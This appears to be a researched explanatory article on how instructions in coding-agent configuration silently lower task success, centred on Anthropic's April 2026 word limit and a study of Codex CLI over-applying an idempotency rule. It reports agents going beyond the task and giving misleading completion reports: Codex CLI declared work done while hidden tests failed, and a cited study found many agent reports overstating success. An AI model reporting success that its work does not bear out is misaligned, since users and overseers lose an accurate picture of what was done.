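# How well-meant rules in AI agent configuration lower task performance unnoticed

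## What agent configuration is and when a loss of performance is silent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and looking at the result of each step before taking the next. An agent's configuration is everything its deployer fixes before a task arrives, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and default settings. Standing instructions are rules such as "always run the tests", "never touch the database schema" and "keep answers short". Most of the configuration is sensible advice, but some of it makes agents fail tasks they would otherwise complete, and nothing in the deployer's normal monitoring shows the failure. The evidence for this comes mostly from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

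### A model in a loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, feeds it context and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop from inside OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model returns a message without requesting another tool call. For the task "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant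 source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

Configuration is part of the prompt from the start. In Codex, the first prompt contains a system message, the tool definitions, OpenAI's built-in instructions for the model in use, a note on file permissions, any instructions from the developer's settings file, the user's standing instructions, a description of the working directory and, last, the user's request. Bolin notes that each later prompt in the loop begins with an exact copy of the one before it, so the model receives the standing instructions at every step. A new session starts with an empty context, and the harness loads them again. One line of configuration can therefore affect every step of every task, including tasks its author did not anticipate.

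### The kinds of configuration

Five kinds matter here. They differ in who writes them and in when the model sees them.

| Kind | What it is | Who writes it | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions placed before every conversation | The company that builds the agent product | First, in every session |
| Rules file | A text file in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The project's developers, often with a generator's help | At the start of each session, and at every step after that |
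| Skill | A packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code | Developers, vendors or third parties | A short description at the start, the full text when a task seems to call for it |
| Tool description | The name, purpose and inputs of an action the agent can take | The maker of the harness, or whoever supplies an outside tool | At the start, or when the agent looks the tool up |
| Default setting | A value that holds until someone changes it, such as how much the model reasons before it acts | The vendor, unless the user or project overrides it | Not necessarily as text; it can change how the model runs |

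Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, sort configuration differently, into eight mechanisms across five coding tools. Only rules files (which they call "context files") and skills work in all five. Their list also includes hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. A hook can block a command regardless of how the model interprets the situation, whereas a line in a rules file works only through the model's interpretation of it.

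Deployers often do not know their whole configuration. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* tells users of Claude Code, about its system prompt, "You never see it." The harness also adds text while the agent works, which is why Anthropic has a help entry for people who find Claude following a rule they did not write. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code combines all the CLAUDE.md files it finds, from the organisation's down to the project's, and none replaces another. Under the AGENTS.md convention, by contrast, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's own request overrides every file. In both cases, an agent may be working under rules from several authors who have never compared them.

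### What people put in rules files

The AGENTS.md website has a sample rules file with commands for installing and testing a project, a format for the titles of proposed changes, and a few rules of conduct, such as "Add or update tests for the code you change, even if nobody asked." This rule is a directive, which tells the agent to do something, rather than a prohibition, which tells it not to.

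The often repeated figure of over 60,000 open-source projects with such a file comes from the same site. It doesn't show what share of projects have one, but two surveys estimate this. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, sampled established software repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in March 2026 and found rules files in 4,463 of 36,710, or about 12%. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, took 22,854 popular and active repositories in October and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3%. Among the 89 with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), the share was 59.6%. Zarzycki's repositories were more popular to begin with, and adoption rises with popularity, so the two surveys don't show that adoption doubled in seven months. Neither survey covers private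 company code.

Skills were much rarer in February 2026, when Galster and colleagues found 601 of them in 158 of the 2,853 repositories that had any agent configuration. About 85% of these skills contained only instruction text.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the standard reference on what agent configuration files contain. It surveys 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, but the percentages people quote from it come from a random sample of 332 files that the researchers labelled by hand, so each has a sampling error of up to about five percentage points. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the sampled files, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and system architecture in 68.1%. Security appeared in 14.8% and the speed of the software in 14.5%.

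Zarzycki used language models to label 341,852 individual statements. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and one in ten had more than 3,000. Nearly all projects (98.2%) had at least one rule, and 77.8% prohibited something, although prohibitions made up only about 16% of an average project's binding statements. Roughly half had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. A human reviewer who checked 60 statements agreed with the models on the subject area less than half the time, but on whether a statement was a rule or a description more than 80% of the time, so the totals for rules are more reliable than any breakdown by topic.

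Zarzycki found that 74.0% of the binding statements give no reason. This matters for silent losses because the agent and the next maintainer are left to guess where an unexplained rule stops applying and whether anyone still needs it, respectively. Zarzycki notes that it is an open question whether adding reasons would change what agents do.

### How to tell that a task succeeded

To say that a rule lowers performance, one needs a measure of performance that does not depend on the agent's own account. The usual one is the success rate, the share of tasks whose result passes a fixed check. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, define it formally for coding. Task *i* consists of a description, a repository *Rᵢ*, a set of tests *Tᵢ* and a reference solution that is known to work. The agent receives the description and the repository and produces a change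 *Xᵢ*. Over *n* tasks,

success rate = (number of tasks *i* for which every test in *Tᵢ* passes on *Rᵢ* with *Xᵢ* applied) / *n*.

Some of the tests are new and check the requested behaviour. The researchers confirm that these fail on the original repository and pass on the reference solution. They are called hidden tests because the agent cannot see them while it works. The rest are the project's existing tests that still pass with the reference solution in place, and they catch an agent that breaks existing behaviour while adding something new. The tests are a good but incomplete check, since the full test sets in this benchmark exercised, on average, 75% of the code that the reference solution had changed.

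A single result is weak evidence of how well an agent performs, because the same agent can pass a task and then fail it. Suppose the task is to make an online shop accept discount codes in lower case. On the first run the agent searches for "discount", finds the code comparisons at the checkout and on the refunds page, and fixes both. The hidden tests pass. On the second run, with the same configuration, it searches for "checkout", fixes the comparison there and stops. The refunds page still rejects lower-case codes, so a hidden test fails. The model's output is partly random, and one different search early on can lead the agent to different files and a different result.

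This run-to-run variation is larger than people tend to expect. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by five points or more nearly half the time.

Researchers use ablation to find out what one rule does. They remove one part of the configuration, keep the rest fixed and measure what changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, made pairs of copies of a repository that differed only in one rule or automated check, and ran the same task three times in each copy. Three runs per copy are enough to detect only a very large effect, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration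 Files*, ran 50 sessions per condition and included a baseline with no rules file.

### What stays normal when a loss is silent

Silent degradation is a fall in success rate that produces no error, refusal or failed check in the deployer's normal monitoring. Suppose the shop's rules file in the discount example contains the line "Keep every change as small as possible." The agent finds both comparisons but changes only the one at the checkout, writes a test for it, sees the test pass and reports that lower-case codes work. A reviewer sees a short, tidy change with a test attached, and nobody notices that the refunds page is still broken until a customer tries it.

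The agent in this example obeyed its rule, which is why such losses are hard to catch. McMillan raises the more familiar worry that rules files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. McMillan's experiment counted how often agents began each function with a required comment. The shop's agent would score perfectly on a similar count of how often it followed its rule, despite the loss in performance.

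The agent also reported completion. That report is weak evidence that the work is right, because every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, which marks only the end of the loop.

The agent also passed its own tests. Anthropic advises users to give the agent a check it can run, because otherwise "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". The advice is sound, but a check only catches problems in what it covers. When the agent writes the tests under the same rule that narrowed the change, the tests are likely to miss the same cases the change does.

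User complaints are the remaining signal, and they are noisy. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, Anthropic at first found the reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problem. Whether a loss is silent therefore depends on who is checking and how. A deployer who ran hidden tests after every configuration change might have seen the same loss at once.

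### Other causes of the same symptoms

Prompt injection and software bugs in the harness can also make agents worse. In prompt injection, an outsider plants hostile instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Defences against it are designed to detect text meant to turn the agent against its user's wishes, so they do not help against a rule that the deployer wrote in good faith. According to the trade publication LeadDev, the Claude Code trouble came from two configuration changes (a lowered default for reasoning effort in early March and a new system prompt rule in April) and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning from late March.

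The model can also change while the configuration stays the same. It is then less clear whether the configuration caused a loss of performance, because a rule that helped an older model may hinder its successor. A workable test is ablation, which means removing the instruction while keeping the model and code the same. If the agent then succeeds at tasks it had started failing, the instruction is at least part of the cause.

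### Three kinds of loss

Discussions of whether rules files "hurt" agents tend to confuse two outcomes. In the first, the agent solves fewer tasks, which is what silent degradation means. In the second, it reaches the same result but uses more time or computing. Gloaguen and colleagues found that rules files raised costs by over 20% on average without a significant change in success rate, yet people have cited that study as proof that such files make agents fail.

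Rules files can also reduce unnecessary work. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested them on three Python repositories and detected no gain in correctness, though one way of supplying the instructions cut the number of needless runs of the full test suite. The study was too small to rule out effects on correctness of less than 10 to 15 points. It would not have detected a real loss of five points, so its result does not show that the rules files did no harm.

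The third kind of loss is a worse result on qualities that no test measures. Code can pass every hidden test and still be hard to read, insecure, or nearly identical to code already in the project. A rules file may exist to prevent these problems, but the success rate doesn't measure whether it succeeds. So a rule can lower the success rate while improving the code that does pass, and a team may reasonably accept the lower rate if it knows how large the drop is.

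## The word limit that lowered Claude Code's coding quality in April 2026

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent write less. It removed the instruction four days later because a test had linked it to worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives the wording, the dates and the test result. Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code or its related products, saw no change, so the drop in quality came from the configuration.

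### What the instruction was for

The instruction limited the model's text between tool calls to 25 words, with no exceptions, and its final response to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

Text between tool calls is the running commentary a user sees while the agent works. For the online shop with the discount codes, the agent might use all 25 words on this note: "The checkout matches codes exactly. The refunds page calls a different function, so I'll check that next, then the admin page and the import script."

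Anthropic wanted the limits because Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this verbosity makes the model smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens (words or pieces of words, which vendors count to measure usage). The company tried to reduce the verbosity through training, prompting and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking.

The limits existed before the April release. At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. *Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a close reading of the leaked code, quotes the same two limits, switched on only for Anthropic's employees. A programmer had noted beside them that they saved about 1.2% of output tokens compared with the plain instruction "be concise", and that they were restricted to staff "to measure quality impact first". Anthropic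 therefore suspected that the limits might lower quality. It tested them internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released them to everyone.

By then, *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* (2026) had already recommended that readers put similar limits in their own CLAUDE.md files to get the same saving. When Anthropic later removed the instruction from its system prompt, any limits readers had added remained in their files.

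### Why weeks of testing found nothing

One reason the drop went unnoticed at first is that the initial set of evaluations was too narrow, since a broader set later showed it. Anthropic doesn't say what the broader set added.

Another possible reason is that many employees were using a different version of Claude Code. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) lists the differences in the leaked code. The employees' version told the model to run tests and check the output before reporting that work was complete. For larger changes, such as edits to three or more files, it also started a second agent to try to break the result, and the main agent could not overrule that agent if it failed the work. If the word limits made the model overlook something, the second agent could have caught it before an employee noticed. The public version also had the word limits, but apparently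 not this extra check.

That explanation is an inference. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), an inventory of prompts extracted from each public release, lists a prompt for a verification agent on 17 April, so the public version may have had some form of the check by then. The extra check would explain the clean evaluation results only if Anthropic had run the evaluations on the employees' version, and Anthropic doesn't say which version it used.

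### What the 3% figure measures

Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic ran more line-by-line ablations of the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the instruction in its 20 April release.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If a model passed 60% of the tasks without the limits, a relative fall of 3% would bring it to 58.2%, and a fall of three points to 57%. Anthropic also doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks and runs, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the drop might be run-to-run variation. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same drop. But the drop appeared on one evaluation out of an unknown number, and the more evaluations a company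 runs, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance.

News reports tend to omit this detail. For example, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes "a 3% quality drop", which sounds like a measurement of Claude Code's overall quality.

The 3% loss also may not apply to other prompts. Anthropic wrote that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not name those changes. Removing one line shows only how it affects results alongside the rest of the prompt. According to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, the public prompt at the end of March already included an instruction to be "extra concise", so the word limits may have been added to an existing brevity rule. In a prompt without such a rule, they might lower quality less, or not at all. Someone who copied them into a CLAUDE.md file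 can't assume a 3% loss or rule out a larger one.

Anthropic wrote the limits for Opus 4.7, but they also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports harm for Sonnet 4.6 but gives no figure.

### A default that Anthropic lowered knowingly

The word limits were in force for only four days, so they can't account for the complaints in March. Two other changes overlapped with that period.

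| Change | In force | Whom it affected | What Anthropic knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Nothing |
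| Word limits | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No loss found in several weeks of testing |

At high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's internal tests showed that, on most tasks, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less waiting. The company made medium the default and explained why in an in-product dialog, where users could also change the setting. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, the company reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

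Some Pro and Max subscribers may have had the lower default effort for two weeks longer than Anthropic's account suggests, if claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) is right. This summary of the release notes for 22 April lists a rise in default effort to high for both plans.

The effort setting and the word limits both made the agent worse at some tasks in exchange for less waiting or less text. Anthropic had measured how the effort setting affected both quality and waiting time before choosing the default, and users who disagreed could switch back, but it misjudged how much people valued the lost quality. Anthropic believed the word limits would not reduce quality at all, so it had no tradeoff to explain to users. Only the word limits fit the definition of silent degradation well, since the effort default lowered quality by a known amount and Anthropic had announced the change.

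### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

The dates in the table suggest why Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation. In late March, a user who kept the default effort setting and returned to old sessions after a break would have met two problems at once, while a user who had raised the setting and finished every task in one sitting would have noticed nothing. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force from 11 to 15 April, so the first user might have seen Claude Code recover and then get worse again.

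How often the bug affected users depended heavily on their working habits. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, counted 11 Claude Code sessions left open for later and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. The bug would have affected such a user constantly, although Anthropic considered it a corner case.

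The word limits were also hard to notice because they arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model and disliked the results could easily blame the model. In the Hacker News thread on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users called Opus 4.7 worse than its predecessor, while another saw "a clear increase in smarts". One commenter wrote an essay describing an app and asked Claude four times for an implementation plan, clarifying one ambiguous part of the essay after the first attempt. The first and fourth plans were very good and the second and third were poor, although the model settings stayed the same, so the commenter suspected that luck explained some of the perceived decline.

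Chance variation in results would easily hide a loss of this size from any one user. If the drop was three percentage points and a user gave the agent ten tasks a day for the four days, the limits would have caused about one additional failure in 40 tasks. Even a very attentive user could not tell that failure apart from the others.

### How a limit on visible text could harm code

A cap on commentary has no obvious connection to the quality of the code. Anthropic has stated that verbosity makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems and that longer thinking generally gives better output. It has not explained how the limits led to worse results, so any account of the mechanism is inference.

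The simplest explanation is that a word limit removes text the language model could have used later. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In an agent, that text includes commentary from earlier steps. If the shop's agent writes that the refunds page calls a different function, that sentence can influence every later edit. Under a tight limit, the agent may never write it and may then miss the refunds page.

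But the models also produce reasoning separately from their commentary, and the limits did not mention it. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation history, so the agent could make its notes there. The limits would therefore do harm only if the commentary contributes something that the reasoning doesn't, or if an instruction to write less also shortens the reasoning.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that the reasoning got shorter. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models 1,055 programming problems, either alone or with additional material around them. Qwen3.5-27B produced about 3.6 times fewer reasoning tokens when a problem was part of a longer conversation than when it got the problem alone. Text that has nothing to do with reasoning can therefore greatly change how long a model reasons. The experiment did not include brevity rules, though, so it shows only that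 it is plausible for such rules to shorten reasoning.

The evidence that the commentary itself helps is weaker. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared six tool designs for coding agents, some of which gave the agent a place to write intermediate notes. The notes had limited effect because they rarely changed how the agent reasoned. Adding a place for notes is different from restricting the notes a model already writes, but the result still counts against the idea that visible notes contribute much to performance.

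Experiments on how output length affects accuracy have had mixed results. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a cap of 1,024 tokens cut the accuracy of the model Phi-4-reasoning from 72.23% to 53.48%. The cap covered all output, including the reasoning, and the model normally used about 6,000 tokens. This result doesn't prove that brevity is harmful, because running out of space before reaching an answer is very different from being told to keep commentary short.

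*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite effect. Telling large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26.3 points on problems where they had done worse than small models, apparently because long answers had obscured correct reasoning. Choosing problems that way leaves unusual room for improvement, and on one benchmark brevity slightly widened the gap between large and small models. The questions also had short answers and involved no files to keep track of.

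The effect may also depend on the model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) measured how many words models used per reasoning step on programming tasks. Gemini-2.0-FT averaged about 44 words per step when it succeeded and 67 when it failed. Qwen-QwQ did better on hard tasks with fewer, more detailed steps. Both models are now old. Difficult problems can also cause both wordiness and failure, so cutting words might not have helped Gemini. Still, the results are a reason to test a brevity rule on each model separately.

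A direct test would run the same tasks with and without the word limits and record both the success rate and the length of the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning got shorter along with the commentary, spillover would be the leading explanation. Anthropic has published no such comparison. Some brevity rules are designed to avoid this problem. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, used a "caveman" instruction that tells the model to drop articles and filler from its visible answers while leaving its thinking intact. It remains unclear whether a model can shorten its answers this way without also cutting its thinking.

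### When the text the agent reads gets shorter

Brevity can also apply to what goes into the model, such as the output of commands, which can be very long. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes tests that paired GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, with RTK, a utility that shortens command output before the agent reads it.

RTK shortened some individual outputs. But when it removed something the model needed, the model sometimes opened the original output or ran the command again. Each recovery step added a turn to the loop and more text to the prompt. On average, tasks took longer and used more tokens than before, while the completion rate held steady. GitHub limits this conclusion to its own setup and workloads.

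GitHub then built its own compressor, and early versions lowered task success. One of them shortened the output of `git diff`, the command that lists changes to code, and agents kept going back to the original. The version that GitHub released leaves source code and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged, and mainly compresses repetitive output from installing, building and testing software. GitHub detected no statistically significant fall in success on the tasks where the compressor was active. GitHub also stopped numbering the lines of files that the agent reads, since its current editing tools don't use the numbers. That lowered the cost of running the model by roughly 5% in offline tests, and success rates stayed within their normal variation.

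Shortening is safe when the removed text was useless, but that is hard to know in advance. The comparison with Claude Code also suggests why the word limits were harder to catch. When part of a command's output is missing, an agent can fetch it again, and the additional calls show up in the logs and on the bill. GitHub used such calls as a warning sign. But if an agent has skipped a line of thought, it has nothing to fetch and may finish sooner. This last point is an inference from the two cases, as neither company tested it.

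In a case closer to Anthropic's, GitHub had Copilot rewrite the instructions for launching helper agents, which cut them by about half. The offline tests looked fine, but an experiment with real users showed that the rewrite had turned a caution about running agents in parallel into a strict scheduling rule, so independent agents waited for each other. GitHub stopped the experiment, wrote a test for the missing behaviour and replaced the rule with a single sentence that leaves the decision to the model.

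### Whether the wording stayed after the reversal

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the verbosity instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quotes the phrases "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", neither of which comes from the word limits.

Claude Code had other brevity instructions. On 17 April, Piebald's inventory listed a very short one asking for short and concise responses, and a longer section called "Communication style" that asks for brief updates during tool use and concise summaries at the end. The inventory's 22 June edition still lists "Communication style", unchanged in length at 297 tokens. The Reddit user was right that Claude Code still had instructions to be brief, but Anthropic had announced only the removal of the numeric limits.

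The evidence that Anthropic removed those limits is the company's own statement. The inventory's 17 April edition has no separate entry for them, even though they were in force that day, so their absence from a later edition wouldn't show that the company had removed them.

InfoQ goes further and treats the Reddit user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The user reported better output after writing a script that runs before each edit and counters five kinds of mistake. Because the script changes so many things at once, it can't show which of them helped. Its targets included the softer phrases and the model's training, but not the numeric limits.

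Anthropic still encourages brevity. Willison noted that with Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a request for "focused and concise" responses to the prompt for its Claude chat assistant. In August 2026, Claude Code got a "Concise" output style, according to Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026). Users turn this style on themselves, so they at least know that their agent is working under a brevity rule.

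## The rule about repeated requests that made Codex CLI fail hidden tests

Anthropic never explained how its word limits lowered coding quality, but a later experiment shows more clearly how a sensible instruction can do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file for financial and healthcare software. Three performed about as well with the file as without it. OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, fell from passing 99.0% of the hidden tests to 67.7% because it applied a rule about repeated requests in tasks that did not require it.

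### What an idempotency key does

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent because a second identical request changes nothing, whereas a second request to charge a card takes the money again.

The difference matters because networks lose messages. Suppose the online shop's app sends a request to charge a customer £40 and gets no reply. The charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. If the app tries again, the customer may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the shop may never get its money.

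*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, describes a common remedy. The app generates a unique value, the idempotency key, and puts it in a header, a labelled line sent with the request. If the app retries, it sends the same key. The server recognises the key and returns the result of the first attempt instead of charging the card again.

A server can also require an idempotency key. Jena and Dalal recommend that it return an error for any request without one. They also require the server's operator to publish its idempotency rules. A caller who doesn't know about the requirement will send requests without a key, and the server will reject them all.

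### Four agents and three conditions

Dhuri built twenty small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, each in its own repository with a main file of 57 to 123 lines. Each repository had a three-step task, and the agent's code from one step carried over into the next. Before any agent ran, Dhuri wrote hidden tests to check the behaviour that the task text described, such as which addresses the application responds to and what it returns. Each repository had 5 to 12 tests at the final step.

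Claude Code worked through all twenty repositories. Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked through the first twelve. The three conditions were no rules file, the 278-word rules file, and a neutral 280-word file with no checkable rules. The neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of extra text in the prompt.

The agents ran on 24 and 25 October 2026. The day before, Dhuri had deposited the hypotheses, the criteria for judging them and the analysis code in a public archive, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

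### How the agent passed its own tests and failed the hidden ones

Most of the rules file covered matters like money arithmetic, password storage and logging. One line applied to "any handler that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls)". A handler is the code that answers requests at one route, or address, of an application, and a webhook is an automatic message from one service to another. Under this rule, such a handler "requires and checks a caller-supplied idempotency key before applying effects".

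In one of the access-control repositories, the first step was to let callers create and list API keys, which are credentials that programs use to identify themselves and are unrelated to idempotency keys. Codex CLI wrote the creation route to reject any request without an idempotency key. Its own tests sent one, so they passed. The agent reported that all 17 tests had passed and mentioned in the same message that creating an API key now required the idempotency key header.

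The task had not asked for idempotency keys, so the hidden tests sent requests without the header. The new route rejected those requests, and only one of the three hidden tests for that step passed. The feature worked for any caller who sent the header, but someone who had read only the task description would not have known to send it.

Two other lines in the file were relevant to the decision. One told the agent to resolve ambiguous requirements by choosing "the strictest reading consistent with the task", which favours adding a key wherever a caller might repeat a request. But the same line ended with "Do not invent scope", and the other told the agent to "implement exactly what each task asks", both of which favour leaving the key out. Dhuri had not planned this conflict; the text came from an earlier study and Dhuri had not reconciled it with the new tasks.

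### One agent's loss inside an average of four

The scores below are the average share of hidden tests passed at the end of the third step.

| Agent | Repositories compared | No file | Rules file | Neutral file | Change with the rules file, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% | −1.4 |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% | −31.2 |
| Gemini CLI | 12 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 0.0 |
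| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% | −2.4 |
| All four | 56 | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% | −7.7 |
| All except Codex CLI | 44 | | | | −1.3 |

The last column covers only repositories that an agent finished both with and without the rules file, so it doesn't always equal the difference between the two averages. Gemini CLI, for example, finished one more repository without the file than with it.

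This score is less strict than the success rate, which counts a task only if every test passes. Without the file, Codex CLI scored 99.0%, which means it failed only one test across its twelve repositories and fully passed eleven of them. With the file, its score fell in six repositories, so it fully passed at most six.

The pooled fall of 7.7 points is a poor summary because Codex CLI's twelve repositories account for about 6.7 of those points. A study with a different mix of agents would have produced a different average. The registered hypothesis was that the file would lower performance by no more than five points across all the agents. The 95% interval for the pooled loss ran from 2.6 to 13.4 points, so the verdict was "inconclusive". No registered prediction covered Codex CLI's loss on its own.

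The small changes for the other agents may well be run-to-run variation. Claude Code did worse with the neutral file than with the rules file, although the neutral file contained no rule to misapply. Variation of that size can't explain Codex CLI's 31-point loss, even though the interval for that loss is wide, from 11.3 to 53.2 points.

Codex CLI's perfect score with the neutral file also rules out the explanation that any extra page of text distracts it. The case against the idempotency line rests on the agent's messages. In all six repositories where the score fell, the agent mentioned the added key requirement, and the hidden tests never send a key. This is strong evidence that the requirement broke the tests, but Dhuri did not rerun the tasks with only the idempotency line removed, or with only the "strictest reading" line removed. It is therefore unclear whether Codex CLI would have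 applied the rule as widely without the latter.

The agent applied the rule widely. The rule's examples were webhooks and payment calls, but the four repositories with the worst results were two for access control, one for claims and one for scheduling. A payments repository lost four of its eight tests, and another claims repository lost one of nine.

### Reports of completion

With the rules file, Codex CLI worked through 36 steps. In 11 of them, it reported the task complete, with all its tests passing, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. No other agent passed fewer than half of the hidden tests on any step in this part of the experiment, under any condition.

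Those 11 steps come from only four repositories. In each, the agent added the key requirement in the first step, and the next two steps inherited the failure. That makes twelve failed steps, but the count of 11 leaves out one in which the agent reported passing tests without calling the task complete. It would be more accurate to describe the result as four mistakes than as 11 false reports.

It's also debatable whether the reports were false. The tests the agent mentioned had passed, and Dhuri is careful to describe a gap between the report and the task rather than a lie. The messages mentioned the new requirement without indicating that it went beyond the task. A user who knew that callers would send no key could have caught the problem by reading the messages closely.

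A user who relied on the usual signals would have missed the problem. Codex CLI ran its tests before every final message, and they passed. It used about 15,000 more tokens per three-step task than without a configuration file, on an average of 292,000, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark for a different failure. It tests whether coding agents read every file they are supposed to review, and it counts agents that skip files as overclaiming only if they present the incomplete work as complete. Codex CLI had skipped nothing and, by its interpretation of the rules, had finished the work, so asking it to list unfinished work would probably not have exposed the problem.

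Unreliable reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. Of 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated success, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure the database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

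Yang and colleagues did not compare configurations, so their figures don't show how many bad reports come from rules files. The 339 claims also include only those that users caught, so losses like Codex CLI's, where nothing looks wrong until someone calls the route without a key, are probably underrepresented.

### Whether the agent, the rule or the test was wrong

Dhuri rightly considers the agent's reading defensible. Almost any request that changes data can time out, and the caller may then send it again. If the request creates an API key, repeating it could leave two valid credentials where the caller wanted one. The words "webhooks, payment calls" could be the full list of cases or just two examples, and an agent told to choose the strictest reading can reasonably treat them as examples.

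Under the AGENTS.md convention, a user's request takes precedence over a rules file, so the agent arguably should not have followed the rule. But an agent can apply that precedence only when it recognises a conflict, and a task that doesn't mention idempotency doesn't openly conflict with a rule that requires it. To see the conflict, the agent had to consider who would call the route. It could then have made the key optional, checking it when a caller sent one and handling the request normally otherwise. That version should have passed the hidden tests and kept some protection against repeated requests, but it would have disobeyed the rule, which uses the word "requires".

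That one word causes much of the problem, because protection against repeats is mostly internal to the server, whereas a mandatory key changes what every caller must send. Like most of the rules Zarzycki surveyed, the line also gives no reason. If it had specified which routes need a key and what harm the key prevents, the agent would have had less to guess. Dhuri accepts that the line could be better but doesn't think this excuses rules files in general, because a team writes a rule once and every agent then interprets it at every step.

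The tests can also be questioned, because Dhuri wrote the rules file, the tasks and the tests, and made the tests follow the task wherever it disagreed with the file. A team that wanted keys on every such route would have written tests that followed the file. Codex CLI would then have been the only agent to follow the rule in the repositories where its score fell, and the other three agents' high scores would have hidden the fact that they ignored it.

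So the 31 points measure how far Codex CLI departed from the tasks as Dhuri understood them. Dhuri's understanding is still the more useful standard in most projects, because other software will call a feature the way the request described it, and those calls will fail if the agent built it differently. The agent made a reasonable choice under a badly worded rule, and the rule's author could most easily have prevented the loss.

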